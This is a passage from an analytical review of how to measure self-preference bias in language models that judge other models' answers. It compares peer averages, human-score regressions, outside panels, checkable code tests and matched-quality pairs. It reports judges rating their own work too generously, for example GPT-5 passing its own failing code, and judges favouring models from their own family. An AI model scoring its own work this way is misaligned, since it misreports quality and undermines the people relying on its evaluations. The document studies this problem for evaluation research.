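None of these corrections can detect an error that all the judges make, because the error becomes part of $q_i$, the quality of a model's answers as the judges see it. If a model scores itself correctly but every other judge gives it an extra point because its answers are long, its self term is −1 and it seems to underrate itself.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an error that AI judges share. When AI judges rated how wordy models were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The AI judges' ratings of models' behaviour also agreed with the models' self-reports, while human ratings of the same responses did not. According to the study, using several judges or reversing the order of the answers deals with differences between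 judges but not with biases they share.

In *K-Bench*, Grok and Qwen gave scores within a point of each other on 91% of the results, which makes Sol the exception. But Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that Grok and Qwen were right. The judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where their scores differed by an average of 1.47 points, compared with 0.59 for communication. If Sol noticed scientific errors in its rivals' work that the other two missed, some of its 0.83 points would come from better judging rather than self-preference. No human scored any of the results, so the data can't show whether this happened.

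The eleven-model study compared its judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 400 conversations. The judges' majority verdict matched the human verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Shared errors were therefore uncommon, but these judges, unlike those in *K-Bench*, had a reference answer to compare each response with.

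## When the peer average is a poor reference

The self-peer gap equals a model's bias only if its peers' errors about it average to zero. They may not, because peers can all make the same mistake, have less knowledge than the model they judge, come from the same developer, or be too few for their errors to cancel.

### Errors that every judge makes

Suppose a model's long answers deserve a 7 out of 10 and a rival's short answers deserve a 7.5. If every judge, including the model itself, adds a point for length, they all give the long answers an 8 and wrongly rank them first. The self-peer gap is then zero in both scores and ranks.

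AI judges respond to length in similar ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that wordiness ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed response length more closely than human ratings did. No judge rated models from its own developer, so self-preference can't explain the pattern. However, these ratings measured wordiness, not quality, and a judge can detect that an answer is long without giving it a higher quality score.

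The same study's ratings of responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, are closer to a measure of quality. Models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same responses. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation with the AI judges' ratings. AI judges and the models they judge may therefore share standards that people don't hold, although with 25 models the difference between the two correlations was barely significant.

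In the medical study, longer answers to the clinical questions ranked higher. Ansari and colleagues found an even stronger pattern in the consultations, where doubling the length went with a rank 1.66 to 3.00 places better. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since completeness was one of the five criteria. Physicians had not finished their blind review of the answers when the study came out, so we can't tell from its data how much of the advantage was undeserved.

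Adding more judges removes only the errors that differ between them. If the errors of $m$ peers all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two peers have correlation $\rho$, then the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 (own calculation). *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites Guneet Kohli's study *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which attributes this loss of diversity to correlated errors.

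Even when the peer average is a poor reference, the gap can still show whether a judge treats its own answers specially. A judge that gives every long answer an extra point isn't treating its own answers specially, and its gap of zero correctly reflects that. But a gap of zero doesn't mean the judge's self-scores are accurate.

### A judge that is right when its peers are wrong

If a model answers ten questions correctly and marks all ten answers as correct, but its peers wrongly reject two of them, the model accepts 100% of its answers and the peers accept 80%. The gap is 20 percentage points without any favouritism. The judge matrix would contain the same numbers if those two answers had been wrong and only the peers had noticed.

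A human author may know things about a text that no reader can see, such as what a vague sentence was meant to say. A model judging its own answer usually has no such advantage. In the medical study, for example, each judge read its own answer as one of eight unlabelled texts. But the judge has the same training as the model that wrote the answer, so it may have learned about a drug interaction that its peers have not. Such differences in knowledge are most likely on obscure subjects, or when one model is much more capable than the others.

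Brueckner and colleagues found such differences in ability on individual scientific tasks. On 23 of the 178 tasks in *K-Bench*, a majority of judges considered exactly one model's work fully successful. That model was Claude Opus 5 on 14 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 7. The only model that can do a task may also be better at recognising a correct solution, though checking work is often easier than producing it.

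A judge that shares the author's knowledge also shares its blind spots. In the mathematics experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the largest Qwen2.5 model still preferred its own answer in most cases where that answer was wrong. The same gap between self-rankings and peer rankings can therefore come from superior knowledge or from a repeated mistake.

One way to tell superior knowledge from self-preference is to check how well the judge assesses other models. A judge that knows more than its peers should also assess other models' answers more accurately than they do. Testing this requires an outside reference, which *K-Bench* lacks. Of the 335 results that two judges accepted and one rejected, Sol rejected 311. A majority vote treats Sol as wrong in all of these cases, but Sol may have found real errors.

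The other evidence about Sol doesn't settle whether it looked more carefully than the other two judges. Sol reported the highest average confidence of the three, at 0.92 out of 1, but opened the fewest files, an average of 3.65 per assessment compared with 4.12 for Qwen and 4.22 for Grok. Opening fewer files is a weak reason to doubt that Sol looked more carefully, since one file may be enough to find a serious error.

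### Peers from the same family

Two models from the same developer often have similar training and write in similar ways. If one favours the other, the peer average rises and the gap understates self-preference. Suppose a model overrates itself by a point and has two peers, an accurate judge from another developer and a model from the same developer that also overrates it by a point. The peer average is half a point too high, so the gap is 0.5 instead of 1. With six accurate judges and the same overrating model as peers, the gap is 0.86.

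Sol may have shown family preference toward GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model. Sol ranked Luna second of the nine models in *K-Bench*, while Grok and Qwen both ranked it fourth. Sol scored Luna 0.43 points lower than those two judges did, but it scored comparable models from other companies 1.53 points lower, so it was 1.10 points more lenient toward Luna.

Sol's lenient score for Luna made the estimate of Sol's strictness with other models too low. Without Luna in the comparison, Sol's adjusted gap rises from 0.83 to 0.91 points (own arithmetic). Luna wasn't a judge, so it couldn't affect Sol's peer average.

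Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether Sol recognised a related model or disagreed with the other judges about quality. There is some reason to suspect a real disagreement. The judges flagged overclaiming in 6% of their assessments of Sol's work and 10% for Luna's, compared with at least 27% for each of the other seven models. Sol may give more weight to honesty than the other judges do. However, these figures include Sol's own assessments.

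The medical study included two models from each of four developers. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't isolate how a model ranks answers from the other model in its family.

The published averages do allow a rough separation. Let $a$ be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answers higher than unrelated judges do, and let $s$ be the same figure for its sibling. Each model has seven peers, of which one is a sibling, so

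$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22.$$

If the family average gives equal weight to both judges, the estimated preference is about 1.39 places for the model itself and 1.16 for its sibling. This suggests that including siblings among the peers reduced the average self-peer gap by about 0.17 places, from the 1.39 it would have been with only unrelated peers.

Both figures are somewhat inflated, because unrelated judges also rank an answer lower by moving their own families' answers up. Without this effect, models placed their siblings' answers about 0.84 places too high on average, compared with 1.07 for their own (own arithmetic), so siblings got most of the favour that models gave themselves.

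Awuni and colleagues measured family preference in a study where no model judged its own answers. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A family's support is the share of comparisons its answers won, counting a comparison as half a win if the judge changed its choice when the order changed.

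| Family | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other three | Family preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(Rounding explains the small difference in the Llama row.)

The last column applies the self-peer gap to families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would give different results, because that comparison also reflects how good the answers are. By that measure, Qwen's preference was 16.0 points and Yi's was almost zero, even though their family preferences in the table are equal.

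The researchers also checked whether human judgments of quality could explain the preference. They used the 248 answer pairs that all four judges had assessed and on which two human annotators agreed. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model left the estimated family effect almost unchanged. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the original 400 pairs, so smaller differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

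Familiarity may explain part of the effect. The judges found answers from their own family easier to predict, assigning each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

The simplest remedy is to leave siblings out of the peer average, though this makes the panel smaller. Xu and colleagues didn't have to do this in their translation study, because their three judges came from three companies. But peers from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves.

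### Too few peers

With only two peers, the gap can depend heavily on which models they are. The ranks for Bemba-to-English translation give these gaps when each peer serves as the only reference (own arithmetic):

| Model | Gap against Gemini | Gap against GPT | Gap against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT | 0.03 | – | 0.36 |
| Claude | 0.47 | 0.76 | – |

Gemini and Claude each rank themselves higher than either peer ranks them. GPT's gap nearly disappears when Gemini is the reference, and the confidence intervals for GPT's rank of itself and Gemini's rank of GPT overlap. Xu and colleagues report intervals that don't overlap, but those are for one judge's ranks of the three models, whereas a self-peer gap compares different judges' ranks of one model.

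The researchers calculated these intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 200 texts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculated the average ranks, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the averages might change with a different sample of texts. It doesn't show how much the peer average might change with different peers, because every repetition uses the same three judges.

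If peers were a random sample from a large population of judges, the variance of the peer average would be approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{peers}}}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $m$ the number of peers. The bootstrap estimates only the first term. More texts shrink that term but leave the second unchanged.

For GPT, the two peer ranks of 1.21 and 1.54 have a standard deviation of 0.23. A standard 95% interval for the average rank across a larger population of judges would extend 2.1 places in each direction, more than the whole range from first to third. With seven peers and the same standard deviation, it would extend 0.22 places (own arithmetic). Real AI models aren't a random sample of such a population, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that two peers are weak evidence about judges in general.

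*K-Bench* has the same limitation. Its bootstrap resamples user requests but keeps the same judges, and Brueckner and colleagues note that the intervals don't account for variation between judges or the choice of panel. Grok's adjusted gap of 0.11 is the average of 0.28 against Sol and −0.06 against Qwen (own arithmetic), so whether Grok seems to favour itself depends on which peer is used for comparison.

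A practical check is to recalculate the result with each judge removed in turn. Awuni and colleagues did this for the average family preference, which was 6.7 points with all four judges. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, and was between 7.1 and 9.1 when one of the other three was removed instead. The preference was positive in every case, but its size depended on which judges were included.

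The choice of panel also affected which answers won. When one judge on a panel was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the results differed from those of a balanced panel with one judge from each family. The balanced panel's result doesn't depend on which candidate has a related judge, though it isn't necessarily correct.

### Training judges to agree

Some researchers use the consensus of several judges as a training target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge pairs of answers, which gave 450,000 judgments. Each judge's choices determined a set of Elo ratings, a system that originally ranked chess players. After each comparison, the rating of model $i$ changes as follows:

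$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(r-\hat p).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\hat p$ is the win probability predicted by the current ratings. A surprising result therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one. The constant $K$ scales the change and is normally the same for every comparison.

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) adds a small neural network that adjusts each comparison. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If one answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network can reduce $K$, so the comparison counts for less, or turn a clear win into a partial one. Training uses no human labels and pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings.

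The method relies on judges having different biases that partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce a bias most judges share, such as a preference for wordy answers. Their mathematical argument uses a simplified version of the method in which each judge's error moves part of the way towards the average error. Suppose three judges' scores for a model are off by +4, −1 and 0 points, an average of +1. If each error moves halfway to that average, the errors become +2.5, 0 and +0.5.

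The total size of the errors falls from 5 points to 3, but the judge that was exactly right is now wrong by half a point. The average error is still 1, because moving every judge towards the average doesn't change the average. If all three judges had started with an error of 1, nothing would have changed.

The researchers then tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human preference labels. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The narrower range isn't independent evidence that the self-ratings became more accurate, because the training rewarded agreement.

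The human labels provide a better test. UDA raised the judges' average correlation with human preferences from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge, although Zhang and colleagues say that it may make an exceptionally well-calibrated judge slightly less accurate.

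Another experiment shows that judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. The researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer and trained the network again. The judges' ratings of each model were even closer together, with an average standard deviation of 66 rating points, compared with 71 for the full method and 194 before any adjustment. But their correlation with human preferences fell to 0.510, below the original 0.651. The network needed information about the judge's own answer to bring the ratings closer to human preferences.

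### How peer rankings compare with human votes

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can rank one another as people would. Six models each ranked all six answers to a question, including their own, without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers used several voting methods to combine these rankings and compared the results with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena.

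Self-rankings matched the human votes weakly and inconsistently. The combined rankings matched them better, even with self-rankings included. The match was closest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing, where quality is more a matter of taste.

How the researchers combined the rankings also mattered. On one set of general questions, the six individual judges had average correlations with the human ranking of between 0.02 and 0.31. A simple average of their rankings had a correlation of 0.30, slightly below the best judge. The Kemeny–Young method, which chooses the order that conflicts with the fewest pairwise preferences, reached 0.37. By Kendall's rank correlation, another measure of agreement, the simple average beat every individual judge, scoring 0.32 when the highest judge scored 0.29.

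These correlations are low partly because the human reference is an overall leaderboard rather than votes on the same answers. If the top model on the leaderboard answers one question badly, judges that correctly rank it last on that question seem to disagree with people. The six models also came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so two of each model's five peers came from its own developer. If family preference is as strong here as in the medical study, the peers' rankings would share some errors.

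### The defence of peer consensus

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a stronger reference than those of two peers. They argue that peer consensus is a good substitute where human evaluation isn't feasible, as with translations from Bemba or Aymara. This is a good reason to use peers, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Models are trained on little text in these languages, so their judgment is most likely to be poor in them.

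They also say that every model ranked itself first across the conditions they tested, which suggests a systematic effect. The pattern isn't quite that consistent. On chatbot questions in Korean, for example, Gemini ranked itself 0.068 places lower than its peers ranked it.

Their other argument is that the bias persists when MetricX-QE, the independent translation metric, replaces the models as grader. This check covers only the writing-only condition, where the average gaps for translation into English were still positive, so peers' grading errors can't fully explain the advantage of writing the test. Not every model had that advantage. On the 50 most varied texts from each model, the gap was 0.170 for Gemini and 0.195 for GPT, but −0.045 for Claude.

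Testing whether models grade their own work too generously would require MetricX-QE to rank the same translations that the models graded. The gaps in the grading-only condition still rely on two peers for each model.

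## Other stand-ins for true quality

Researchers have replaced the peer average with human scores, panels of outside models, answers that a program can check, and pairs of answers of equal quality. Another method compares a judge's votes for its own losing answers with its votes for another model's losing answers. Whether a judge looks biased can depend on which of these references researchers use.

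### Human scores in a regression

People and models may use the same scale differently. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) therefore object to the 2024 definition by Xu and colleagues, which subtracts human scores from model scores as if both had the same distribution.

Suppose a judge's score is always 0.4 plus 0.6 times the human score. The judge gives 0.7 to an answer that people score at 0.5, and 1 to an answer that they score at 1. It treats every author alike, but the 2024 formula gives it a bias of 0.2 if people score its own answers at 0.5 and no bias if they score them at 1. The objection is weaker against Xu's finding that bias grew as models revised their work, since each model presumably kept using the scale in the same way.

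Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for such differences with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a judge's score:

$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[m \text{ related to } j] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}.$$

The left side is the score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on criterion $d$, such as completeness. These are the terms on the right:

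| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | A starting level common to all judges |
| $\delta_j$ | The judge's general leniency or strictness |
| $\beta_j S_{idm}$ | The human score, multiplied by how strongly the judge responds to it |
| $\gamma_j$ | Points the judge adds to its own answers |
| $\lambda_{F(j)}$ | Points the judge adds to answers by other models in its family |
| $\eta_d$ | A shift for the criterion, in case models score it higher or lower than people do |
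| $\varepsilon_{idmj}$ | The remaining error |

The coefficient $\gamma_j$ estimates self-preference. It corresponds to the self term in the additive model, except that judges can now also differ in how sharply they distinguish good answers from bad ($\beta_j$).

If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives 0.4 to a rival's answer that people score at 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer of the same quality. If people score the judge's own answers at 0.3 and its rivals' at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48 (own arithmetic). The raw scores then look fair because the bias offsets the lower quality of the judge's own answers.

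The researchers collected 5,364 answers to 596 prompts from nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models. The same nine models judged the answers on six criteria, and three trained people rated every answer on each criterion. Using human ratings as the stand-in for true quality is expensive, because this design required nearly 97,000 of them.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the regression predicted from the human scores. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself, mainly because it gave its own answers low scores for faithfulness to the source. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, and the gap between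 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

Noise in the human scores can look like self-preference. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most answers scored near the top, where agreement is easy. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.28. Noisy human scores predict a judge's scores less well, so the regression underestimates $\beta_j$ and leaves part of the real difference in quality unexplained.

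Suppose a judge scores every answer exactly right, and its own answers are 0.10 better than its rivals'. If noise makes up half the variance of the human scores among answers by the same author, the estimated $\beta_j$ is 0.5 instead of 1. The regression then attributes 0.05 of the difference to quality and the other 0.05 to self-preference (own arithmetic). The same error would make a weak model seem to underrate itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates.

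The regression also assumes that people and judges share any other biases. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression counts that preference for length as self-preference. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the results, so length was not a serious problem here.

### Replacing the human scores with an excluded family's

In another check, the researchers replaced the human scores with model scores. They removed one model family's answers and judgments from the data, used that family's average scores for the remaining answers as the reference, and repeated this for each family. The results stayed similar. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B still underrated itself.

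This is encouraging for peer averages because model scores can lead to much the same conclusions as human ones. But the check had advantages that an ordinary peer average lacks. The reference judges had no answers of their own in the comparison and were not related to the judge under test. The regression also corrected for each judge's leniency and sensitivity, which a simple self-peer gap does not do.

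The agreement also does not show that either set of estimates is correct. Model scores can be noisy too, and noise in either reference would make strong models seem to favour themselves.

### A panel of outside judges

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as outside reference models. Each judge under test saw its own answer and a rival's in both orders and chose between them. The reference models judged the same pair, and the researchers combined their verdicts into a "gold judgment".

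The DBG score is the judge's win rate by its own verdicts minus its win rate by the gold judgments. In the notation of their model of pairwise choice,

$$\text{DBG}_A = E\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality and $b_A$ is judge A's bias towards its own answers. The second term assumes that the outside models' biases are small or cancel out.

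These are some of the results on 500 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots (the scores are own arithmetic where the paper gives only win rates):

| Judge | Rival | Win rate by own verdict | Win rate by gold judgment | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 27.9% | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5% | 72.1% | 0.4 |
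| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 40.7% | 30.6% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 69.4% | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 51.4% | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it | 61.0% | 48.6% | 12.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

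The panel costs far less than human raters and works on open-ended tasks. To test it, the researchers had people compare answers to 100 instructions for each of three pairs of models. The panel agreed with the human verdict 74% of the time, and the win rates it produced were within 3 points of the human ones, so many of its errors cancelled out. But a 3-point error is larger than the DBG scores of the biggest models in the table, so those scores can't show whether these models are slightly biased.

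The score also shrinks when one model is much better than the other. A bias of 1 raises a judge's win rate by 23 points if the answers are equally good, but by 3 points if its own answers have a quality advantage of 3 (own arithmetic). The reasoning model QwQ-32B won 92.4% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the gold judgments and 93.0% by its own. Its DBG score was 0.6, and could not have exceeded 7.6 however biased the model was.

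Random voting is a more serious problem. A judge that flips a coin gives itself a win rate of 50%. If its answers deserve to win only 28% of the time, its DBG score is 22 points, although it favours nobody. Llama-3.1-8B, in the first row of the table, is almost exactly in this position. The last two rows are better evidence of self-preference. The gold judgments rated those two models nearly equal, so coin flips would have given DBG scores close to zero, yet each judge put itself well ahead.

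Random voting could also explain why a change of style seemed to help. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B in the same "attractive" style, and the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But its win rate by its own verdict hardly moved, from 49.5% to 49.8%. The score fell because its win rate by the gold judgments rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. (These gold judgments came from only two outside models, since DeepSeek-V3 had done the rewriting.)

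### Another model's losing answer

Roytburg and colleagues separate self-preference from poor judging by replacing the judge's answer with another model's. They start with questions on which judge $J$ wrote a worse answer than a rival $R$, and record the probability that $J$ votes for its own answer anyway. They then find another model $K$ whose answer to the same question was also worse than $R$'s, and record the probability that $J$ votes for that one. The average difference is the evaluator quality baseline's estimate of self-preference:

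$$T = E\big[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\big],$$

where $s_J(o_J, o_R)$ is the probability that $J$ prefers its own answer to the rival's. If several models gave losing answers, the researchers average over them. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad votes for both losing answers about equally often, so $T$ is near zero.

The researchers applied this test to data from four earlier studies, including the answers and gold judgments from *Beyond the Surface*. These are the results for the Qwen2.5-Instruct models on AlpacaEval (the third column is own arithmetic):

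| Model size (parameters) | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

By this measure, the three smallest models don't favour themselves. The larger ones vote for their own losing answers less often than the small ones do, but they vote for other models' losing answers even less often. The effect of size is therefore the reverse of what the DBG scores suggest, though the two measures capture different things. The smallest model is still a poor choice of judge, because its random votes help weak answers, including its own.

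About half of the earlier results remain statistically significant under the test. In their conference abstract, Roytburg and colleagues give the share as 51% of "examples", meaning combinations of a judge and a dataset. In the paper's main table, 28 of 54 results are significant (own count). These include all six results for translation and truthfulness and seven of eleven on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but only two of eleven in competition mathematics.

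None of the four results for news summaries holds up. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for another model's. This weakens the early evidence from Panickssery and colleagues, who ran these experiments.

The paper also reports that poor judging accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The conference's plain-language summary instead describes 89.6% of reported instances as showing no real self-preference, but the paper's figure measures the size of the effect, not the number of cases. The figure also depends on the starting measure, which is the probability that a judge votes for its own losing answer. A judge that flips a coin starts at 50% on that measure but doesn't start with a self-peer gap of 50 points, so the figure doesn't imply that self-peer gaps are 90% too large.

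A result that loses significance doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B was 9.4 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's. The model had only 29 wrong answers to test, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The main assumption is that the two losing answers are equally bad. The researchers know only that both lost to the same rival, and one may have lost narrowly while the other was nonsense. Judges' overall win rates correlated strongly (0.85) with those of their stand-ins, and stricter ways of choosing the stand-in gave similar results with more uncertainty. The matching rule also allows stand-ins from the judge's own model family. If a judge favours its whole family, its votes for a relative's losing answer reduce the measured difference.

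### Answers that a program can check

On some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used such tasks in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* to study rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, has programming problems, and the researchers treated each software test as a criterion. Twelve models answered the questions, and each then judged every answer against each of its criteria.

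The measure starts with the criteria that a model's answers fail. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly marks as passes. The overestimation ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge overlooks its own failures as often as other models'. Dividing by its errors about others keeps a generally lenient judge from looking biased. The average leaves out models from the judge's own family, since favoring them would lower the ratio.

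Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. The table shows a selection:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
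| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. It failed only 337 tests, but as a judge it passed itself on 128 of them. A ratio can be large simply because its denominator is small, so the percentages matter too. Maverick gave itself a bigger advantage than GPT-oss-120B did, at 20 percentage points against 17, but its ratio is much lower because it passed most failures no matter which model wrote the code.

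The ratio also has a ceiling. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio, which was 1.03, could not exceed 1.04 (own arithmetic). The twelve ratios on IFEval ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53 because it had failed only 32 criteria.

A strong model's failures may be harder to spot, since it gets the easy problems right. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 209 software tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own code (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 12.80). The ratio for GPT-oss-120B was less consistent. When the researchers grouped answers by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them, it was 1.13 in one group and 8.36 in the next harder one.

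GPT-5 may pass its own faulty code because it misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing and when judging. Whatever the cause, the software tests show that its verdict is wrong, which a peer average could not establish. Checkable answers make such errors easy to prove, but only some tasks have them, and how a judge treats its own code may not reliably predict how it treats its own essays.

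No program can check medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different developers as the reference. After a correction for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel did. The panel included GPT-oss-120B, and removing it raised that model's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B had therefore seemed unbiased only when its own verdicts were part of the reference.

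### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge should have no consistent preference for its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs without human help. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers averaged the two scores and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal.

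Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the rate at which the judge picked its own answer. To get the baseline, they gave the judge pairs of equally good answers by other models, chose one answer in each pair as the target in advance, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times.

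Of the twenty models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, picking its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, picking its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to underrate itself on everyday requests, but it passed its own faulty code 1.78 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. The two studies used different tasks and different stand-ins for true quality, so we can't tell which caused the contrast.

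The researchers also tested whether each model could judge answers, using pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the twenty picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those did little better than chance. Their self-preference figures mean little. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, had a difference of −0.1 points, but only because it almost never picked the same answer when the order was reversed. Among the models that passed this test, the better judges did not consistently show less self-preference.

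The baseline can remove the effect of presentation order but not a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it removes both. The definition includes each pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so every consistent choice adds one win and one loss. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent choices, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that writes long answers and prefers them regardless of who wrote them will still seem to favour itself.

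The scores used to judge whether two answers are equal are also imprecise. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Suppose one model's answers average 9 and another's 8, and each gets 8.5 on some question. If half the variation in scores is noise, the best estimates of true quality are 8.75 and 8.25 (own arithmetic). Comparing answers with equal scores would then tend to overstate strong models' self-preference and understate that of weak models.

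Human judgments give the method some support. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose these answers to be hard to separate, so agreement may be higher on ordinary ones.

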